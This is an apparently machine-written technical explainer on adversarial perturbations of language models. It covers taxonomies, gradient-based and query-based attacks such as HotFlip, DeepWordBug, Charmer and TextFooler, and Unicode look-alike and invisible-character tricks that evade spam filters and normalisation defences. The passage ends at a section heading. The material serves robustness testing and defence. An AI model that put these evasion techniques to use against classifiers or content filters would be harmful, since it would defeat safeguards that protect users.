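# Perturbations for testing and training the robustness of language models, from character edits to embedding space

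## Kinds of text perturbation and how they are classified

A perturbation is a controlled change to the input of a machine-learning model. When the input is text, the change may be a typing error, a synonym, an extra sentence, or a little noise added to the numbers that represent the words inside the model. Researchers perturb inputs to find where a model fails, and they train models on perturbed inputs to make those failures rarer. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, trace the practice to computer vision experiments in which changes too small for people to notice made image classifiers give wrong answers, and they credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang with bringing it to text in 2017.

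An adversarial example is a perturbed input, found by search, that makes a model wrong although the correct answer has not changed. For example, a classifier might label film reviews as positive or negative. The correct label for the invented review "The film was slow but surprisingly good" is positive, and it stays positive if "good" is replaced with "decent". If a search found this replacement and it changes the classifier's output to negative, the new review is an adversarial example.

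### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These tokens may be characters, parts of words or whole words. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The vocabulary starts as single bytes, and an algorithm repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens.

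Each token then becomes a vector. With a vocabulary of K tokens, a token's one-hot vector has K entries, all 0 except for a single 1 at that token's position. Multiplying this vector by a table with K rows picks out one row, which is the token's embedding. The embedding is a much shorter list of numbers, learned in training, that represents the token in all later computation. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, called the embedding space. Only K points in this space correspond to tokens, and the points between them don't correspond to anything a person could type.

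The loss, written L, measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the correct label for the review is "positive", the loss is 0.11 when the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 when it gives a probability of 0.2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each input number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise the loss.

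### Why a pixel can be nudged and a word cannot

For images this works almost at once. If x is the list of pixel values and y the correct label, the fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ε is a small constant and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient entry. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) has it, the gradient fixes for each pixel whether its intensity should go up or down, and the method then shifts all pixels simultaneously. A last step clips the values to the legal range, from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. A pixel at 120 becomes 122, which is a perfectly good pixel. The effect can be large because the small steps add up. To a first approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and an image has many thousands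 of them.

To apply this step to a word, suppose the embedding of "good" had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.3), and the gradient there were (−2, 1). With ε = 0.1, the step leads to (0.7, 0.4), and the loss should rise by about 0.3. But no token has the embedding (0.7, 0.4), so an attacker who wants text has to round to the nearest token. That token may be "good" again, which undoes the perturbation, or a more distant word with a different meaning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, warn of the second outcome, since the closest legible token can be far from the starting point.

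Zhang and colleagues add two differences between text and images that better rounding would not remove. People notice a changed word but not a slightly brighter pixel. Changing one word can also change the meaning of a text, as deleting "not" may reverse a review, whereas changing one pixel does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal.

### Classification by space and size

Researchers perturb either the text itself or the vectors that represent it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) use this division in their survey of natural language processing (NLP), *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*. They separate discrete space, the set of possible texts, from the continuous space of vectors, and sort the discrete methods by the size of the unit that changes. The table gives their classes and example methods, with the film review added.

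| Space | Level | Example methods | The review after such a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Character | HotFlip, DeepWordBug, Synthetic-Noise | The film was slow but surprisingly godo |
| Discrete | Word | GenAdv, PWWS, SEM, BERT-ATTACK, TextFooler, SememePSO | The film was slow but surprisingly decent |
| Discrete | Sentence | AdvSQuAD, SCPNs, CAT-Gen, TAILOR | Though slow, the film was surprisingly good |
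| Discrete | Mixed | CheckList, Polyjuice, MAYA | Though slow, the movie was surprisingly godo |
| Continuous | Embedding | AT & VAT, Natural-adversary, FreeLB, ALUM | Wording unchanged; the vector of "good" moves slightly |

HotFlip, TextFooler and FreeLB represent much of the field. HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacements, TextFooler replaces the words that matter most to the prediction with synonyms, and FreeLB adds noise to embeddings during training.

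The levels reflect how large an edit looks to a reader, but the size of the change in the model's input can be quite different. Swapping two letters is the smallest edit in the table, but it can turn "good" into "godo", which is unlikely to be a single token. The tokeniser may then split it into two tokens unrelated to "good", such as "god" and "o". Replacing "good" with "decent" changes every letter but may change only one token.

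*When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) still sorts perturbations by size, using a language model to rewrite each query at five levels: character, word, syntax, paraphrase and "rambling". Other recent lists classify perturbations by the part of the input that changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) groups them into word manipulation, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, padding at the start and end of the prompt, and paraphrase. The longest of these lists is *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue from IBM with 68 perturbations in 11 families. Several of them have no obvious place in the 2021 table: a changed line break, quotation marks around the whole input, list markers, and invisible zero-width characters. A size scale can classify these as very small character edits, but that hides the fact that they all leave every visible word unchanged.

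### Classification by what the attacker knows

Classifying perturbations by space and size leaves out how much access to the model a method needs. Li and colleagues classify attacks by a combination of the attacker's knowledge, the space, and the type of perturbation. Their white-box attacks use the model's parameters and hence its gradients, grey-box attacks use the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, and black-box attacks use only its final answers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish only between attacks that use the model's internals and attacks that just query it. "Black-box" without further qualification covers all attacks that just query the model, including grey-box attacks.

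| Knowledge | Space | Types of perturbation | Methods also in the first table |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Continuous | Word substitution, character editing, universal perturbation | None |
| White-box | Discrete | Word substitution, universal perturbation | HotFlip |
| Grey-box | Discrete | Word substitution, character editing | GenAdv, SememePSO, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, DeepWordBug |
| Black-box | Continuous | Paraphrase | Natural-adversary |
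| Black-box | Generation model only | Paraphrase | SCPNs |

HotFlip and TextFooler could make the same word change, but HotFlip requires access to the model's weights. A tester whose only access to a commercial model is an interface that returns just an answer cannot use the methods in the first three rows.

The crossing also splits the continuous row of the earlier table. Natural-adversary encodes a whole sentence as one vector, moves that vector, and uses a text generator to turn the result back into readable text. FreeLB moves the vectors of individual tokens during training and never converts them back to text. Wang and colleagues put both under "embedding space". Li and colleagues classify only attacks, and FreeLB does not appear in their table.

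The boundaries between levels of perturbation are loose. Wang and colleagues list HotFlip as a character-level method, while Li and colleagues list it under word substitution. HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would raise the loss. This works for any unit with a vector, so the person running it chooses the level.

Universal perturbations also fit the size scale badly, because the attacker chooses one phrase, of any length, to cause errors when added to many different inputs. Li and colleagues cite "natural energy efficiency", a phrase that one such search produced and that could follow the film review as easily as any other text. They classify universal perturbations as a separate type, while Wang and colleagues discuss them as "input-agnostic" but leave them out of their table.

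Retokenisation fits neither scheme. The tokeniser returns one standard sequence of tokens for a string, but other sequences from the same vocabulary also spell it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) gives the example of "probable", which can also reach the model as "prob" followed by "able". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines the allowed set for a string x as all token sequences t from the vocabulary with decode(t) = x. In the film review, "surprisingly" might enter as "surprising" and "ly". No character, word or sentence changes, so the edit distance is zero. Retokenisation is also not an embedding perturbation in the usual sense, because every vector the model receives belongs to a real token.

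Retokenisation affects results even though the wording stays the same. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, using English inputs split into tokens at random. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found average losses of 9.9% of the normal score for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the wording doesn't change, retokenisation is one of the cleanest perturbations for testing, but it requires control over the tokens, which someone who can only send text does not have.

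### Searching for failures and training against them

Testing and training both start from a set of allowed perturbations. A(x) denotes the set of all perturbed versions of x that the rules permit. These rules are called constraints, and they may limit the number of edits or require a minimum similarity of meaning. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), A(x) contains every text in which each word of x is either kept or replaced with one from a fixed list of similar words. In embedding space, A(x) usually contains every point x + δ for which the length of δ is at most ε, the perturbation radius.

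To identify a failure, take an input that the model f classifies correctly and

find x′ ∈ A(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y.

To train against such failures, choose the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ ∈ A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where E is the average over training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this objective for images and pointed out that its inner part is an attack and its outer part is training. Adversarial training alternates between the two: perturb each example so as to raise the current model's loss, then update the parameters to lower it. If the inner maximum really is small for an input, no allowed perturbation can do much harm there. The trouble is that a search returns the worst case it happened to find, which may fall short of the worst case there is. A failed attack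 therefore proves little, whereas a successful one settles the matter for that input, provided y is still the right answer.

Testing with random noise estimates the average loss over A(x), or over whatever typing errors a program generates, and the maximum can be far higher. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured this gap on six small models, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. They picked up to 30% of the token positions at random. At each one they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the loss most. As a control, they put a random token at each position the attack had changed. For the smallest GPT-2, random tokens raised the loss from 3.92 on clean text to 8.52, and chosen tokens raised it to 11.03. Chosen tokens raised the loss more than random ones on all six models, at both 5% and 30%.

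Most of that advantage came from trying out candidates. When the shortlist held only one, so that the gradient alone determined the choice, the loss reached only 8.91. Even the full attack is not a true worst case, because it still picked positions at random. Chan and colleagues also did not require the text to keep its meaning, so their results measure how much damage search adds, but not how often a meaning-preserving edit would mislead these models.

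Whether an edit is fair depends first on the label. Wang and colleagues separate two properties that are easy to run together. A label-preserving edit leaves the correct answer as it was, while a semantics-preserving edit leaves the meaning of the text as it was. Add "The cinema was half empty" to the film review and the meaning changes, but the review is still positive. (Romanou and colleagues call an edit semantics-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it is lost, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues mean by label-preserving.)

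Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label to a new one, y′, and a model fails if it still answers "positive". Li and colleagues call such cases "obstinate" adversarial examples and cite experiments in which adversarially trained models were vulnerable to them. This is a risk of adversarial training, since a model can become insensitive to small edits by ignoring words that matter.

### What the tests measure

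Suppose a model correctly labels 90 of the 100 reviews in a test set, giving it a clean accuracy of 90%. An attack then tries label-preserving perturbations on those 90 and makes the model mislabel 60. The model still labels 30 of the 100 correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 30%. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack works, here 60 out of 90, or 67%. Li and colleagues divide by the whole test set instead and would report 60% for the same experiment, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

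The two measures can also rank models differently. A second model with a clean accuracy of 50% and an attack success rate of 40% has the same 30% accuracy under attack, because it started with a lower accuracy but lost far less of it to the attack.

The query count is the number of times the attack runs the model. Li and colleagues count the perturbed texts the attack evaluates before it finds a valid adversarial example. If the 60 successes took 7,200 queries in total, the average is 120. If the 30 failures each ran to a limit of 500 queries, including them raises the average to 247 per attempted review. A model that looks robust at a limit of 500 may not look robust at 5,000, so accuracy under attack means little without the attack, the constraints and the query limit used to measure it.

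Accuracy alone can entirely hide the effect of random noise, because the noise may accidentally correct some answers while breaking others. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed the accuracy of any tested model, even though around fifty of each model's answers changed.

### The size of the discrete search

An attacker would like to test every text in A(x) and be done. Take a passage with 20 replaceable words and 50 substitutes for each. Every position then offers 51 choices, because the original word may stay, and the number of texts is

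51²⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁴

including the unperturbed one. At a billion texts a second, checking them all would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ years. Even the seven words of the film review would give 51⁷, or roughly 900 billion. The figures are no worse than in real data: with at most eight neighbours per word, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ possible perturbations for the film reviews in a standard dataset, IMDB, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

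Limiting the number of edits greatly reduces the number of candidate texts when the limit is small. The 20-word passage has 1,001 candidates with at most one change, 476,001 with at most two and about 143 million with at most three. *SAFER* (2020), which deals with provable robustness to synonym swaps, states that the number of candidates generally grows exponentially with the number of words the attacker may change.

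The continuous search is easier in practice, although it has infinitely many candidates, because the gradient gives a direction to move in at every point. Mądry and colleagues tested image classifiers with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small gradient step that raises the loss and then moves the input back within the radius if it has left it. From 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a single run comes close to the worst case that gradient-based methods can find.

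Text attacks have to use approximate searches. The simplest goes through the passage one word at a time, tries 50 substitutes for each word and keeps the one that raises the model's loss the most. A full pass over a 20-word passage takes 1,000 queries. This search can miss two substitutions that would fool the model together if neither raises the loss alone.

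## Testing with character edits

Character edits are the natural test for a model that will read badly spelt text. The way to pick the edits depends on whether the errors come from people mistyping, scanners misreading print, or spammers misspelling words on purpose to get past filters. For typing errors, random edits at realistic rates are enough. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which tests detectors of machine-written text, for example, mixes kinds of typo in proportions that an earlier study measured. A scanner tends to confuse similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m" or "l" and "1", so a test for scanned text should draw its edits from such pairs. Random edits understate the danger of deliberate misspellings, so the tester has to search for harmful edits.

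Most methods build on four operations: swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or substitute one for another. These might turn "film" into "flim", "flm", "fiolm" or "fikm". The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, so a swap counts as 2 and each of the other operations as 1. Li and colleagues note that readers cope well with misspellings that keep some of a word's form or sound. A few character edits therefore usually preserve a text's correct label, without requiring a list of synonyms.

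A character edit sometimes produces another word, and for short words this is quite likely. Three of the four possible deletions in "good" leave "god" or "goo", and "slow" is one substitution away from "show", "snow" and "glow". Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, consider it unlikely that an edit will produce another word, since seven letters can form about 8 billion strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. Such an edit amounts to a word substitution and may change the label, so HotFlip rejects any that produces a word in the vocabulary.

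### Choosing edits from the gradient

The film review has 39 characters, counting spaces. With an alphabet of 70 characters, a single substitution can produce 39 × 69 = 2,691 different texts, and a tester could run the model on each one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates the effect of every substitution from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient.

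The model they attacked reads text character by character, so each character enters as a one-hot vector, here with 70 entries. To flip character a to character b at some position, HotFlip lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. Written as a vector v, the flip is −1 in the first of these places, +1 in the second and 0 everywhere else in the text. Adding v to the input x gives exactly the one-hot form of the new text, so there is nothing to round. For a very small step, the change in the loss is the gradient multiplied by the step, and HotFlip applies this rule to the whole flip:

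L(x + v) − L(x) ≈ ∇ₓL · v = ∂L/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

The gradient has an entry for every character of the alphabet at each position, including the 69 that do not appear there. Subtracting entries is therefore enough to rank all 2,691 flips.

Suppose the model gives the review a 0.90 probability of being positive, which is a loss of 0.11. Suppose also that the gradient entry for "o" is −0.4 at the second "o" of "good". The table compares three flips at that position, using invented numbers.

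| New word | Gradient entry for the new letter | Estimated rise in loss | Probability of "positive" after the flip | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gopd | 0.5 | 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| gord | 0.3 | 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| goed | −0.3 | −0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

HotFlip would choose "gopd", although "gord" does more than four times the damage. The estimate is wrong because the gradient is the slope of the loss at the original text, and a flip moves far from that text. Let t run from 0 at "good" to 1 at "gopd". If the loss along that line is 0.11 + 0.9t − 0.65t², its slope at the start is 0.9, but the curve bends downward and the loss ends at only 0.36. A tester who can run extra queries can use the estimates to shortlist flips, then run the model on those, as Chan and colleagues did.

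HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips. If each word sits in a row of slots padded with blanks, inserting "p" in the middle of "good" turns g-o-o-d-blank into g-o-p-o-d. The third slot changes from "o" to "p", the fourth from "d" to "o" and the fifth from blank to "d", and the estimate is the sum of the three differences. A deletion is also a chain of flips, with the later characters shifting to the left. Longer chains add up more terms, so HotFlip divides each estimate by the length of its vector, which is √(2N) for N flips, or 1.41 for a single flip and 2.45 for this insertion.

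One edit is often not enough, and the best pair of edits may not include the best single edit. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several candidates at once. It applies each of the b edits with the highest estimates to get b new texts, and computes a new gradient for each text. It then ranks all possible next edits by the sum of the estimates so far, keeps the best b, and continues for r rounds. With b = 1, this is a greedy search, which never reconsiders an edit.

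Beam search takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam of 10 and three edits to the film review, that is at most 30 of each. Running the model on every possible edit at every stage of the same search would take around 10 × 3 × 39 × 70 = 81,900 forward passes. An exhaustive search would have to cover about 3 billion texts with exactly three substitutions. Beam search needs far fewer passes because it skips nearly all of these texts, so it may miss the worst one.

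Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts short news items from the AG's News dataset into four topics. The attack used a beam size of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters in an item. It succeeded on more than 90% of items even when success required the classifier to assign a wrong topic with at least 0.9 confidence. When the required confidence was 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about ten in an item of 240. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a report about Soweto from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

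Crowd workers labelled 600 news items to test whether HotFlip's edits changed the right answer. The classifier had labelled all 600 correctly before HotFlip edited half of them, and it then got every edited item wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the perturbed ones. They disagreed with about one in eight of the clean labels too, so the effect of the edits on readers is the 1.78-point difference.

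### Searching with queries alone

DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, queries the model for its output probabilities instead of using its gradient, which HotFlip requires. It ranks the words by importance and misspells them, starting with the most important, until it reaches a limit on edit distance. The simplest way to score a word is to replace it with an "unknown word" token and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If the model gives the film review a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and 0.55 after "good" is replaced, "good" scores 0.35.

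Two other scores use word order. In "The film was slow but surprisingly good", the head score for "surprisingly" is the model's output for "The film was slow but surprisingly" minus its output for "The film was slow but". The tail score is the output for "surprisingly good" minus the output for "good". A combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, because DeepWordBug applies a random misspelling to each chosen word without checking its effect.

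On AG's News, with a limit of 30 single-letter substitutions, the combined score cut the accuracy of a word-level network from 90.5% to 24.8%. Under the same limit, choosing words at random left accuracy at 89.3%, and choosing them by the size of the gradient left it at 48.5%. Querying the model worked better here than using gradients, even though the gradient method had access to the model's weights. But the limit was generous, since the average item has about 41 words and 30 edits can misspell most of them.

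DeepWordBug's four operations worked about equally well, because the network looked up whole words in a fixed dictionary and turned almost any misspelling into the same "unknown" token. A network that reads characters doesn't have this weakness, but DeepWordBug with its simplest scoring method still cut one such network's accuracy from 90.0% to 30.8%. The open-source attack library TextAttack includes a version of DeepWordBug with all four operations and a limit on edit distance.

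Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, introduced, spends more queries to find fewer edits. It first adds an empty slot before, between and after all the characters, so the film review's 39 characters become 79 positions. Filling an empty slot is then an insertion, and emptying a full one is a deletion. Charmer works in rounds:

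1. It puts a space at each position in turn and records the loss.
2. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss and tries every character of the alphabet there, as well as deletion.
3. It makes the single edit that gives the highest loss, and starts again if the label has not changed.

The limit is 20 edits for AG's News and 10 for the other datasets. With an alphabet of 70, a round on the film review takes 79 queries to choose the positions and 20 × 71 = 1,420 to choose the edit. Trying every edit at every position would take 5,609 queries.

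The table compares the two attacks on the pretrained models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), and on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from 2023. The film reviews are single sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset. For Llama 2, the researchers ran a faster version of Charmer that keeps only one position per round.

| Model | Task | DeepWordBug: success rate | DeepWordBug: edit distance | Charmer: success rate | Charmer: edit distance |
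|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG's News | 60.51% | 11.75 | 98.51% | 3.68 |
| RoBERTa | AG's News | 56.81% | 11.81 | 96.88% | 3.73 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 81.39% | 3.74 | 100% | 1.47 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 84.27% | 4.61 | 99.51% | 1.76 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Film reviews | 50.82% | 5.24 | 95.47% | 2.55 |

The better search fooled BERT on nearly all the news items, with fewer than four edits on average. A tester who had run only DeepWordBug might have concluded that BERT withstands misspellings in about 40% of them. The better search is slower, taking 8.7 seconds per item compared with 0.8 for DeepWordBug.

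Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the apparent success of spelling correctors as a defence depended on strict limits on the attacker. Earlier tests had barred the attacker from editing a word twice, changing its first or last letter, editing words of fewer than four letters, or using anything except lowercase English letters. Under these rules, one defence, which gives similarly spelt words a shared code, held the Charmer attack's success rate on film reviews to 0.96%. When the researchers dropped only the lowercase rule, the rate rose to 98.09%. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 92.43% to 83.94%.

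### Why a small edit can have a large effect

In a model that reads characters, a small network called a character encoder builds each word's vector from its letters. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined how one edit changes this vector. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral". When "talk" was changed to "taln", the nearby words included "tall", "tale" and "talent". The original word was not among the five nearest in either case. They point out that such an encoder gives a vector to any string, even one that is not a word. This makes the space more crowded, so a modest shift can put a misspelling closer to another word than to the original.

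Most current language models look up tokens, so part of the harm from a typing error comes from a changed split, as when "good" is mistyped as "godo" and becomes "god" and "o". Retokenisation changes only the split, while a typing error also misspells the word.

Larger models can often work out the intended word from its context. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests and reports that GPT-4 handled misspellings nearly as well as people. How much this helps depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest noise level. Even the mainly English OLMo models lost less than 10 points at that level when judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is probably because a classifier can lose a few words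 and still have enough evidence for the label, while one misread word can make a whole calculation wrong.

### Changes that a reader cannot see

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and different sequences of its characters can look identical on a screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four ways to exploit this. An attacker can insert invisible characters, or replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, known as a homoglyph. An attacker can also use control characters to display text in a different order from how it is stored, or to remove characters from the display while leaving them in the data.

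The tokeniser works on the stored characters, so an invisible character inside a word may split it into shorter pieces, and a look-alike letter may turn the word into a rare or unknown token. When Boucher and colleagues replaced one "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic look-alike, Google Translate rendered the name in Russian as "father". This swap has the same edit distance as a one-letter typo, so edit distance does not measure how noticeable a change is to a reader.

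Their attack needs no gradients. It starts with random placements of the hidden characters and repeatedly recombines the most harmful ones. They used it on a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or neither, and tried to force each of the three labels in turn. Since one of the three labels was already correct, about a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no attack. With five hidden changes per text, up to 80.0% of attempts succeeded, and 79.6% when the attacker could see only the final label.

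Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models. Boucher and colleagues suspect that either the tokenisers discarded the characters or the training data already contained them.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested hidden characters against spam filters that people use on their phones in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They first sent messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone to see which changes survive delivery. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the control character that reverses text. A tester who feeds strings straight into a model would count the reversal attack as a threat, even though it would not survive sending.

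They then perturbed spam messages and recorded how many each filter still caught. For the visible edits, they changed only common spam keywords, with at most one character changed per word, and did not change links or phone numbers.

| Filter | Unchanged | Letters swapped | Space inserted | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 64.7% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
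| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 63.2% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 69.7% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

A space in the middle of a keyword did nearly as much harm as the hidden changes, probably because it also splits the word. The filters' weakness to visible edits can be avoided. A BERT classifier that Salman and colleagues trained themselves on spam messages still caught 94.1% of spam with inserted spaces, down from 99.0%, although look-alike letters reduced the figure to 41.3%.

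### What input normalisation removes

Normalisation rewrites text into a standard form before the tokeniser splits it. The Unicode standard defines four normalisation forms. All four give accented letters a consistent encoding, and two of them also replace stylistic variants, such as mathematical bold letters, with plain ones. None turns a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters.

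For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium publishes separate security mechanisms, including a table that maps characters to their visual equivalents. The blogger paultendo counts 6,565 characters in this table in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. The table covers only single characters, so it misses pairs such as "rn" for "m". A second post by paultendo, *confusable detection without nfkc*, lists 31 characters that the table and ordinary normalisation treat differently. For example, the table maps the old long "s" to "f", while normalisation maps it to "s". A system that applies both will give different results for these characters depending on the order.

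Deleting invisible characters is simpler, and Boucher and colleagues recommend it wherever an application can do without them. But Persian and several Indian languages need some of these characters for correct spelling, and mapping every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one would ruin Russian text. A multilingual system has to be more selective, for example by changing only words that mix alphabets.

Boucher and colleagues also tried a more general defence, which renders the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. On their translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the translation score on clean text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread ordinary letters.

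## Testing with word substitutions

A spelling corrector can undo many character edits, but replacing "good" with "decent" leaves no misspelling to correct. Word substitutions therefore test whether a model's answer depends on which of several similar words the writer picked. They are also more likely than misspellings to change the meaning of the text, because a reader can usually recognise "good" in "godo" but can't tell that "adequate" has replaced it.

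Every word-substitution method must define which words may replace which, and how to search the resulting texts for one that fools the model. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) treats these as separate steps. The list of substitutes determines A(x), the set of allowed perturbations, and the search determines how much of that set the attack explores. A new attack can therefore have a higher success rate because it searches better or because it allows more substitutions.

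### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. It first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. The importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w), if the predicted label is still Y

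I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)], if the predicted label changes to Z

The extra term ranks words higher if deleting them changes the label. With only two labels, it doubles their scores, because "negative" gains all the probability that "positive" loses. The table applies the formula to the film review with invented probabilities, starting from 0.90 for "positive".

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
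|---|---|---|
| good | 0.35 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| but | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| surprisingly | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| The | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |

TextFooler then removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar. Here "The", "was" and "but" drop out, although "but" came second. That leaves "good", "surprisingly", "film" and "slow", in that order. For each word, TextFooler does the following:

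1. It takes the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, converts the whole text into a vector with a separate model called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and drops the candidate if the similarity falls below a threshold.
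4. It queries the model on the texts that are left. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and goes on to the next word.

In the first step, TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" word vectors, which are separate from the embeddings of the model under attack. Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad" can end up close together. Counter-fitting trains the vectors further to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

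Suppose the sentence-similarity threshold is 0.8 and the vectors offer only the candidates below. All the numbers are again invented.

| Word replaced | Candidate | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | well | | | Dropped as an adverb |
| good | advantageous | 0.71 | | Dropped as too dissimilar |
| good | nice | 0.96 | 0.87 | |
| good | fine | 0.94 | 0.74 | |
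| good | decent | 0.93 | 0.62 | Kept, lowest probability |
| surprisingly | unexpectedly | 0.92 | 0.57 | |
| surprisingly | oddly | 0.88 | 0.46 | Returned |
| surprisingly | strangely | 0.86 | 0.41 | Changes the label, but less similar |

The result is "The film was slow but oddly decent". Finding it took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates. Each replacement is mild, but together they weaken the praise. Most readers would still call the review positive, though with less conviction.

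Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. On single-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words, about three per review, and queried the model 166 times on average. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed and 1,134 queries. The attack therefore flipped 87% of the correct predictions on the short reviews and 85% on IMDB. Older networks did even worse. An LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, had its accuracy on IMDB fall from 89.8% to 0.3%.

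Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they chose words at random but changed the same share of them, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on the short reviews. Removing the sentence-similarity check only lowered accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2%, so at the threshold they used, the check meant to preserve meaning blocked rather few attacks.

### Where the substitutes come from

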